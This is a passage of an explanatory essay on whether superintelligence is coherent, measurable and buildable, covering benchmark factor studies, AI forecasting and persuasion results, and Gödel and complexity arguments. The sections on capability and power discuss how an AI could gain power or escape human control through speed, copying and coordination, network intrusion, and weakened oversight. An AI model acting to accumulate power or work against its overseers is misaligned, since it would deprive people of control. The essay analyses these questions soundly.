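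This may well be right about the best possible protein-folding program. But a superintelligence only has to beat people, not every specialised program. A system could be worse than AlphaFold at protein folding and worse than a chess engine at chess, yet still be far better than any human at both.

Breadth may also be less of a disadvantage than the argument suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. They also allow for a system that sends each question to the right specialised part, as some current models do. Even with a thousand such parts, it would still count as one system under most definitions of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues imagine AI systems that train a specialist copy when needed, run as many instances of it as they want, and later switch them off without losing anything.

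Goldfeder and colleagues then assess a list of existing definitions of intelligence and AGI, asking whether each is feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and conclude that every one fails. They list the same OpenAI wording twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess. Their usual reason for calling a definition inconsistent is that it describes something as "general" but measures it against human abilities. But something can be called general without covering everything, as a general store is. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when a whole field adopts them as its goal, since researchers who believe that humans are general may settle for imitating them. That is a fair warning about research strategy, but it doesn't affect whether a machine could be better than people.

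Their own goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, and they deliberately leave open what counts as useful. If it learned fast enough, it would more or less meet Bostrom's definition, although it might lack any particular skill until someone asked for it. They reject general intelligence, but most people would call the system they recommend superintelligence.

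### Whether AI abilities rise together

Kelly also claimed that no single measure could rank different minds. Psychologists have had something like such a measure for people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether this factor is a real capacity in the brain or just a summary of many overlapping ones.

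Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis find the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between models. For scores in mathematics, coding and reading, that total would capture all of the variation if the three always rose together, but only about a third if they were unrelated.

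An early study by Burnell and colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These were not independent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

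Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) had the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used fewer but newer models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) followed the factor over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a smaller second component. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead assumed a single dimension and checked how well it fitted.

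| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, one suite of tests | Factor analysis | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the variance they share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor with 66% of variance, plus a factor for knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
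| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | First component with 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | First component with about half, second borderline |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks, 1,324 scores | Fitted curve with one ability per model | Average fit (R²) of 0.71 to 0.81 on benchmarks with the most data |

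The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and methods. Ho and colleagues' method, which underlies Epoch AI's capability score, is the least familiar. They give each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty. GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23 per cent and GPT-5 about 88 per cent. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

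Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really describe a model. Even so, a single score for each model predicted results fairly well on most benchmarks. It also predicted the length of the tasks that models can complete, which was not part of the benchmark data, with an R² of 0.85. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

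Some of this agreement between tests is due to the models' release dates. New models tend to beat old ones at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show a strong common factor even if the abilities have little to do with one another. Similarly, children's shoe size correlates with their reading ability because both increase with age. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, but warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. Krakauer tried to correct for this by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release dates explain only part of the agreement.

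The results also depend on the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, and they think this omission may have inflated their general factor. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has absorbed from training. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results partly to collections of tests that cover too little of intelligence.

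The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Models that reason at length seem to gain more on hard mathematics and science than on tests of recall. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges.

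### Uneven abilities

Researchers call AI's abilities jagged, because systems that can prove famous theorems fail at tasks people find easy. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave six leading models 85 picture puzzles that nobody can solve at a glance, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85, and Claude Fable 5, which topped most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved three. Letting the models reason for longer barely helped. Agents that could write their own image-analysis programs reached 24.7 to 50.6 per cent, but they often failed to detect when a program had gone wrong.

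Those models already have successors, and some gaps close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. Leading models scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The large difference between the two setups suggests that test conditions partly explain some apparent weaknesses.

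Google DeepMind researchers found a milder unevenness in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of single questions correctly, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across a family. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four questions in a row right about 89 per cent of the time if its mistakes were independent, so most of the drop comes from small error rates adding up. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

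The gap is much wider in the physical world. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. How much this counts against a claim of superintelligence depends on whether tasks like clearing a table count as cognitive, which most definitions leave unclear.

AI models can have very uneven abilities even when one factor explains most of the differences between their scores. Factor studies compare models with one another, whereas people who call AI jagged are comparing it with humans. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on mathematics and 2, 5 and 8 on a visual test that people might find easy. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, yet even the best model does very badly on the visual test. Factor analysis ignores average scores, so it cannot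 detect a weakness that all models share.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in real systems. It estimated eight abilities for each system, and the resulting profiles had roughly the same shape, though some were higher overall. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest.

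A common factor is therefore decent evidence that "more capable" means something when researchers compare language models, which is more than Kelly allowed. It does not show that people can be measured on the same scale, and it provides little evidence about very different kinds of AI. Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

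Whether the weak abilities will catch up depends partly on why the common factor exists. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component, which mostly separates Claude models from the rest. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became very good at that work without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the world is deep, better models should eventually be able to follow the rope through the tangle without being trained to, but if it is contingent, a system that beats people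 at everything will need developers willing to pay for each missing ability.

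## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Most hopes and fears about superintelligence assume that a system that beats people at every cognitive task could change the world enormously, perhaps against everyone's wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

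### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from human history. People today have much the same brains as people had fifty thousand years ago, but their knowledge, tools and institutions let them fly across oceans and warm the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that human power never depended mainly on individual brains, and that AI is another tool that adds to that power. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is ahead of "people acting with the help of AI".

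Narayanan and Kapoor would rather talk about capability and power than intelligence. Capability is what a system can do on given tasks under given conditions. Power is the ability to change the world in line with one's aims, and it depends on money, equipment, legal rights and other people's cooperation as well as on capability. If a company runs one copy of a program on a sealed computer and gives another copy control of its bank account, the two copies have the same capability but very different power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. But a catastrophe would need two further steps, from capability to power and from power to a loss of human control, and people can intervene at either.

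This distinction is useful, but the charge of incoherence is weaker. It depends on comparing the AI with people who can use that same AI, which DeepMind's definition rules out by limiting people to the technology of 2010. A grandmaster who plays a chess engine's moves will do as well as the engine, but that doesn't make the grandmaster as good at chess. The comparison also assumes that the AI is helping. If a system worked against the people running it, they could not count its abilities as their own, and it would make sense to ask whether it was more capable than they were. So the argument doesn't show that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, though it does show that a definition like Bostrom's, which mentions only cognitive performance, leaves open how much a superintelligence could get done.

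### Cats, emus and chimpanzees

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a funnier case for the same conclusion in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, published on his website Idle Words. He lists the premises he thinks Bostrom's argument needs: thinking minds exist, brains run on ordinary physics, minds much better than ours are possible, computers can still get much faster, an artificial mind would work at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. He finds some of these easy to accept. He grants that the smartest possible mind might be only twice as smart as a person, or might be sixty thousand times as smart.

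Cegłowski then asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could study feline psychology for years and still be unable to talk an unwilling cat into it. An AI on a server would be in a similar position because it has no body and would have to rely on talking. Einstein could have used his arms, but he would have been relying on force rather than physics, and he might still have failed. Cegłowski also cites the "Emu War" of 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus and gave up after the birds scattered.

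These examples show that being cleverer than an opponent doesn't guarantee winning a particular encounter, but they are less convincing about the long run. Most cats that need a vet get to one, because people have towels, food and sedatives. People also decide where cats live and whether they breed. Once Australia offered a bounty for emus, hunters killed tens of thousands of them. Hawking's predicament also differs from an AI's, because an AI could speak to people in their own language and offer to pay them, which Hawking could not do with the cat.

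People who expect superintelligence to be powerful usually compare humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person, but people decide how much forest chimpanzees have left, and a chimpanzee could not have guessed how people would gain that control. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* sets out the worry that people may have as little hope of understanding a superintelligence's powers as a chimpanzee has of understanding ours. Its partial answer is that the laws of physics would constrain a superintelligence as they constrain us, and that it probably would not overturn the laws we already know.

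Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that for most of our species' history, people had no such power over chimpanzees. It came with farming, guns and trade, long after human brains had evolved. Cegłowski makes the related point that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would take centuries to start making chips again, because the ability to make them is spread across a whole civilisation.

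Both points are right, but they explain only why human power took so long to develop. Chimpanzees have had just as long and have not built a civilisation, and the difference in brains is surely a large part of the reason. An AI would also not have to start from scratch, because it learns from much of what people have written and runs in a world that already has factories and people willing to work for money. A better objection to the comparison is that humans design AIs, test them before release and own the buildings that house them, whereas chimpanzees never had such control over humans.

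How much an intelligent agent can do also depends on its starting position. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence that plays chess with only its king and pawns. A mediocre player with a full set of pieces would beat it, because some positions have no winning move. The example shows that intelligence can't overcome every disadvantage. It doesn't establish what resources a real AI would have, which depends mostly on what people give it.

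### Limits that no mind can think its way past

Chess is also a misleading example because, as Narayanan argues in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, most tasks are not like it. He distinguishes three limits on human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a faster calculator can leave people far behind. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is knowledge that nobody has yet. A drug's side effects, for example, are unknown until patients have taken it. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* makes a similar point about training. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself because the rules simulate the game perfectly, but simulating anything in the real world accurately requires a lot of real-world data.

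Prediction has a limit that is possible to calculate, at least in simple cases. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast is useless once the temperature is wrong by more than one degree. If today's measurements are wrong by 1/32 of a degree, the error after t days is

error(t) = (1/32) × 2^(t/2)

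which reaches one degree on day ten. Ten more days would mean five more doublings, and 2^5 = 32, so a twenty-day forecast needs measurements that are 32 times as precise, with an error below a thousandth of a degree. Making the instruments a million times better would add only forty days. Adding a hundred days would take 2^50, or about a thousand trillion, times the precision.

A superintelligence could improve weather forecasts by finding better equations and better places to put thermometers. But it could not work out more precise readings by thinking alone, because many different futures fit the readings it has. *The Power of Intelligence* applies similar reasoning even to a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, which would still have to obey physical law.

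Nobody has measured how long forecast errors take to double in politics, but some political events depend on tiny causes. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. A month earlier, even a perfect forecaster could probably have said little more than that the state was close.

Poor prediction is less of a handicap to someone who can act. One reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay on chaos that uses pinball as an example, points out that good pinball players keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it, rather than calculating where it will be after twenty bounces. People also cope with weather by building roofs and storing grain as well as by forecasting. A limit on foresight is therefore not an equal limit on power, although it does make plans that depend on a long chain of events less likely to work.

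### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making a falsifiable claim. They argue that in some important areas, such as forecasting and persuasion, people are already close to the best performance possible because the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expect this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They acknowledge that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or running out of patience.

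The most eye-catching evidence against them comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that covers a wide variety of events. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, while the contest was still running. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but he warns that results like these are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

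How well a bot appears to forecast also depends a good deal on which opponents are counted. Metaculus enters some bots of its own, which are general-purpose models with a fairly simple prompt. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of them came 33rd out of more than 1,100 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, but only 54 of those entrants answered over three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them.

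A second Metaculus series matches the prediction more closely, because it compares a team of trained humans with a team of bots. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots gave probabilities for the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would assign to the right answer on a single question if the professionals assigned it 60 per cent.

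| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for professionals? | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 59.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and a gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals still look a little better. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus also found that the professionals had the better score on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

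So far the prediction has held. AI has caught up with a team of trained forecasters but has not meaningfully outperformed it. However, the bots closed almost all of a 20-point gap in about a year. They should now level off if the professionals are near the limit of what anyone could foresee, and pull clearly ahead within the next few seasons if not. The change from spring to summer is too small to favour either explanation. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), an Economist article that Jutarnji list published in Croatian, treats the key question as whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. Scores alone can't easily answer it. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, that we can only rank forecasters against one another, because a perfect record means nothing if the questions were easy.

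ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison gets less reliable with time.

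Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment suspects that leading systems are mostly copying that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than the price they were shown, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of entrants tested. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came closest to beating it. This mildly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since it would be expected if the market had already used most of the available information.

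None of these tests quite matches the prediction. Typical Metaculus questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, resolve within months, so the results are little evidence about forecasts of wars or elections several years away. The human forecasters may also have had help from AI, since de Neufville reports that top forecasters already use it for research. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, has begun to collect forecasts of the same events from experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI companies. These should eventually provide a better test on politics.

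Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, which are harder because they predict what would happen if one policy were chosen over another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. He also describes a failure by both human and AI forecasters. In summer 2026, the leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but it solved one in September.

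A bigger problem with using accuracy to measure power is that it leaves out speed and cost. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, an AI system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's documents. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander. A government or company that can get ten thousand forecasts in an afternoon has an advantage over one that can afford ten, even if each forecast is no more accurate. This advantage is possible even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction always holds.

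### The persuasion prediction

There is stronger evidence against the prediction about persuasion. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,200 people took a quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into particular answers in a live chat. The persuader was either a person, who was offered a bonus for success, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants earned money for correct answers, so accepting a wrong one was against their interest. Claude got them to choose the wrong answer about 46 per cent of the time, and the human persuaders about 35 per cent.

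This contradicts the prediction if ordinary people offered a bonus count as trained humans and a few pence count as self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept neither. They had already criticised an earlier study in which the most that people stood to lose was a £20 bonus, which they could give to charity. Getting someone to guess wrongly in a quiz is very different from getting them to empty a savings account or help with a crime, and no researcher could ethically run that experiment. The human persuaders were also not professional negotiators or fraudsters. The result is real evidence against the idea that people are near the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't settle the most important case, where the people being persuaded have much more to lose.

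Other large experiments measure opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 had no reliable advantage.

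*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shift was small but roughly four times the effect that earlier research had found for political advertisements, which trained professionals make. Part of the advantage may come from the conversation itself, since an advertisement can't respond to a voter.

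In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes models persuasive, using 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Gains this large suggest that the models had not yet reached a ceiling. The same methods made the models less accurate, so some of the extra persuasion probably came from false claims.

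### How capability turns into power

Critics of the normal-technology view think it overlooks sources of power that don't require better judgement than a person's. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a large lead in one or two respects may be decisive. A digital mind could think faster than people, make copies of itself and pool what the copies learn. The supplement adds that groups of people have often exploited fairly small leads in technology or planning.

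Coordination may be the least appreciated of these advantages. A human organisation puts much of its effort into getting people to understand one another and work toward the same goals, and a thousand copies of one program might need much less. But history has many examples of the more capable side losing. The United States had far better technology than North Vietnam and still lost, because North Vietnam was willing to accept greater losses.

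In computer security, capability can become power almost at once, because an intruder needs no licence or investors. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's newest models could take over its hardest simulated company network unaided, though nobody was defending it. Most other kinds of power require something from outside the AI system. This is the main reason for calm that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. A better design would not give it permission to run a clinical trial or sign a contract, for example. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that people who write about AGI treat it as something that would magically dissolve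 human institutions.

*AI as Normal Technology* also relies on the slow spread of past inventions to argue that AI will remain like earlier technologies. One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, calls this inference a non sequitur. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that does not show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. The critic has a point, because electricity also spread gradually but could never run a company, as AI might.

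By writing "and should be", Narayanan and Kapoor combine a description of the world with advice about how to keep it that way, and people may not take the advice. An AI can gain access to money, software and decisions without tricking or overpowering anyone, because people hand these over to make the system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, but supervision costs money, and a firm that does less of it can move faster than its rivals. Forecasting is already heading this way. De Neufville considers it settled that AI is a useful tool for forecasters, and thinks the question now is how far it still needs human supervision.

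An external limit can also weaken while the rule behind it stays in place. For example, a bank may require an employee to approve every large payment its AI proposes. If the employee has eight seconds for each one and the AI has been right the last five thousand times, the rule provides little of the control it was meant to give the bank.

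## Arguments that it cannot be built

Some critics think nobody will ever build a superintelligence. Most of their arguments are against human-level AI, but they also apply to superintelligence, because a machine that cannot match people across the board cannot far exceed them at nearly everything.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can list its theorems one by one. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G. That would contradict G, so F would be inconsistent. Since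 F is consistent, it does not prove G, and so G is true.

Lucas used this result against thinking machines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 and 1994. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a computer program can do all the mathematics that some human mathematician can do.
2. The statements that the program can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
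3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the program can't, which contradicts step 1.

The philosophy blog post *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025) still counts this among the serious challenges to the idea that minds are computers. The standard reply is that step 4 is wrong. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that much too. F cannot prove its own consistency. The mathematician would have to know that F is consistent to conclude that G is true, and has no obvious way of finding out. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but F would have to capture everything that a particular person could ever accept as proved, so it might be as complicated as a large part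 of a brain. Nobody could tell by inspection that such a system was free of contradictions.

People can't reliably judge whether much simpler systems are consistent either. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building mathematics on axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern what they accept after careful checking. But a program can check its work too, and careful checking doesn't prove that a system is consistent.

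Being unable to prove a particular sentence is also probably not much of a handicap. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can agree with it without contradiction, but that hardly makes them cleverer than he is.

Penrose also suspects that brains use undiscovered physical processes, perhaps connected with the collapse of the quantum wave function, that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Genewein and colleagues mention this as a dissent from the widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate any physical process with finite resources. If Penrose is right, digital computers may never think as people do. But engineers who understood the new physics could try to build a device that used it, so his proposal would not rule out every machine.

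### Learning to behave like people

A more recent argument is that even if thinking is a kind of computation, and a human-like program can therefore exist, nobody can find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof of this claim.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them. Each situation s is a string of up to n bits, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. B_s contains the behaviours that people might show in situation s, and D is the probability distribution that the examples come from. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

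Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction is the probability that randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which people might show eight. A random choice is then human-like 0.78 per cent of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the required margin over chance is 1/n², or 0.0001, the program needs to be human-like only 0.79 per cent of the time. The other conditions also make Dr Ingenia's task easier. The examples contain no errors or bias, any method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and the method may fail most of the time.

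Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this task is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps finishes after a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A computer that does a billion billion steps a second would take 40,000 years to do that many.

The proof works by contradiction and relies on a puzzle named Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is either 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program can predict y from x every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which is true. Encryption shows why this might be hard. A short program that contains the key can predict every bit of a coded message, but the bits look random to anyone without the key. The computer scientist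 Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the pairs, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. If the program was right clearly more than half the time, a perfect predictor must exist; otherwise, none exists. A fast learning method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

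Like most proofs of this kind, this one assumes that the hardest problems in a class known as NP have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. (In 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would still leave the weaker one standing.)

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They argue that the same applies to large parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning, because anyone who could build the parts and quickly join them could build the whole. In a 2026 news release from Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest were still warning psychologists that research on AI models would never be an adequate substitute for understanding human thought.

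The main problem with the proof is that D changes its meaning partway through. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore establishes that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, and leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the difficult ones. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for a collection of photographs". The same mathematics would then prove that computers can't learn to label photographs, which they have done well since 2012. It would also prove that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

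Real tasks have structure that a learner can exploit, which is also the reply to the No Free Lunch theorem. A learner predicting human chess moves can ignore every illegal move, and the first networks to label photographs well had a design suited to the way images are structured. Most schools produce a timetable even though timetabling is also intractable in general.

A defender could reply that human behaviour has no such helpful structure, because people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. If the examples include people's written working, learning may become much easier. If they leave out both the working and the secret key, it is neither surprising nor interesting that nobody can predict the result. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Perhaps nobody will ever find a suitable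 design for the learner, but that needs a separate argument.

Evolution is a problem for the claim that no feasible process can produce human intelligence. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that a physical process on Earth did produce it. If the task is intractable for physical processes, either the usual assumptions about intractability are false or our existence is an extraordinary fluke. Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour and had billions of years, so this argument does not directly refute van Rooij and colleagues. But it does suggest that there are feasible routes to intelligence other than the one their theorem describes.

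Superintelligence may not require human-like behaviour. Chess engines beat grandmasters with moves that people would not play, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. A system could fail Dr Ingenia's test because its answers were better than a person's.

### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the even broader claim, which they first made in a 2022 book, that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. They argue that the human mind is a complex system, that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system, and that computers can only run mathematical models. They define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and has no fixed range of possible states. They count all organisms and all of inanimate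 nature as complex systems.

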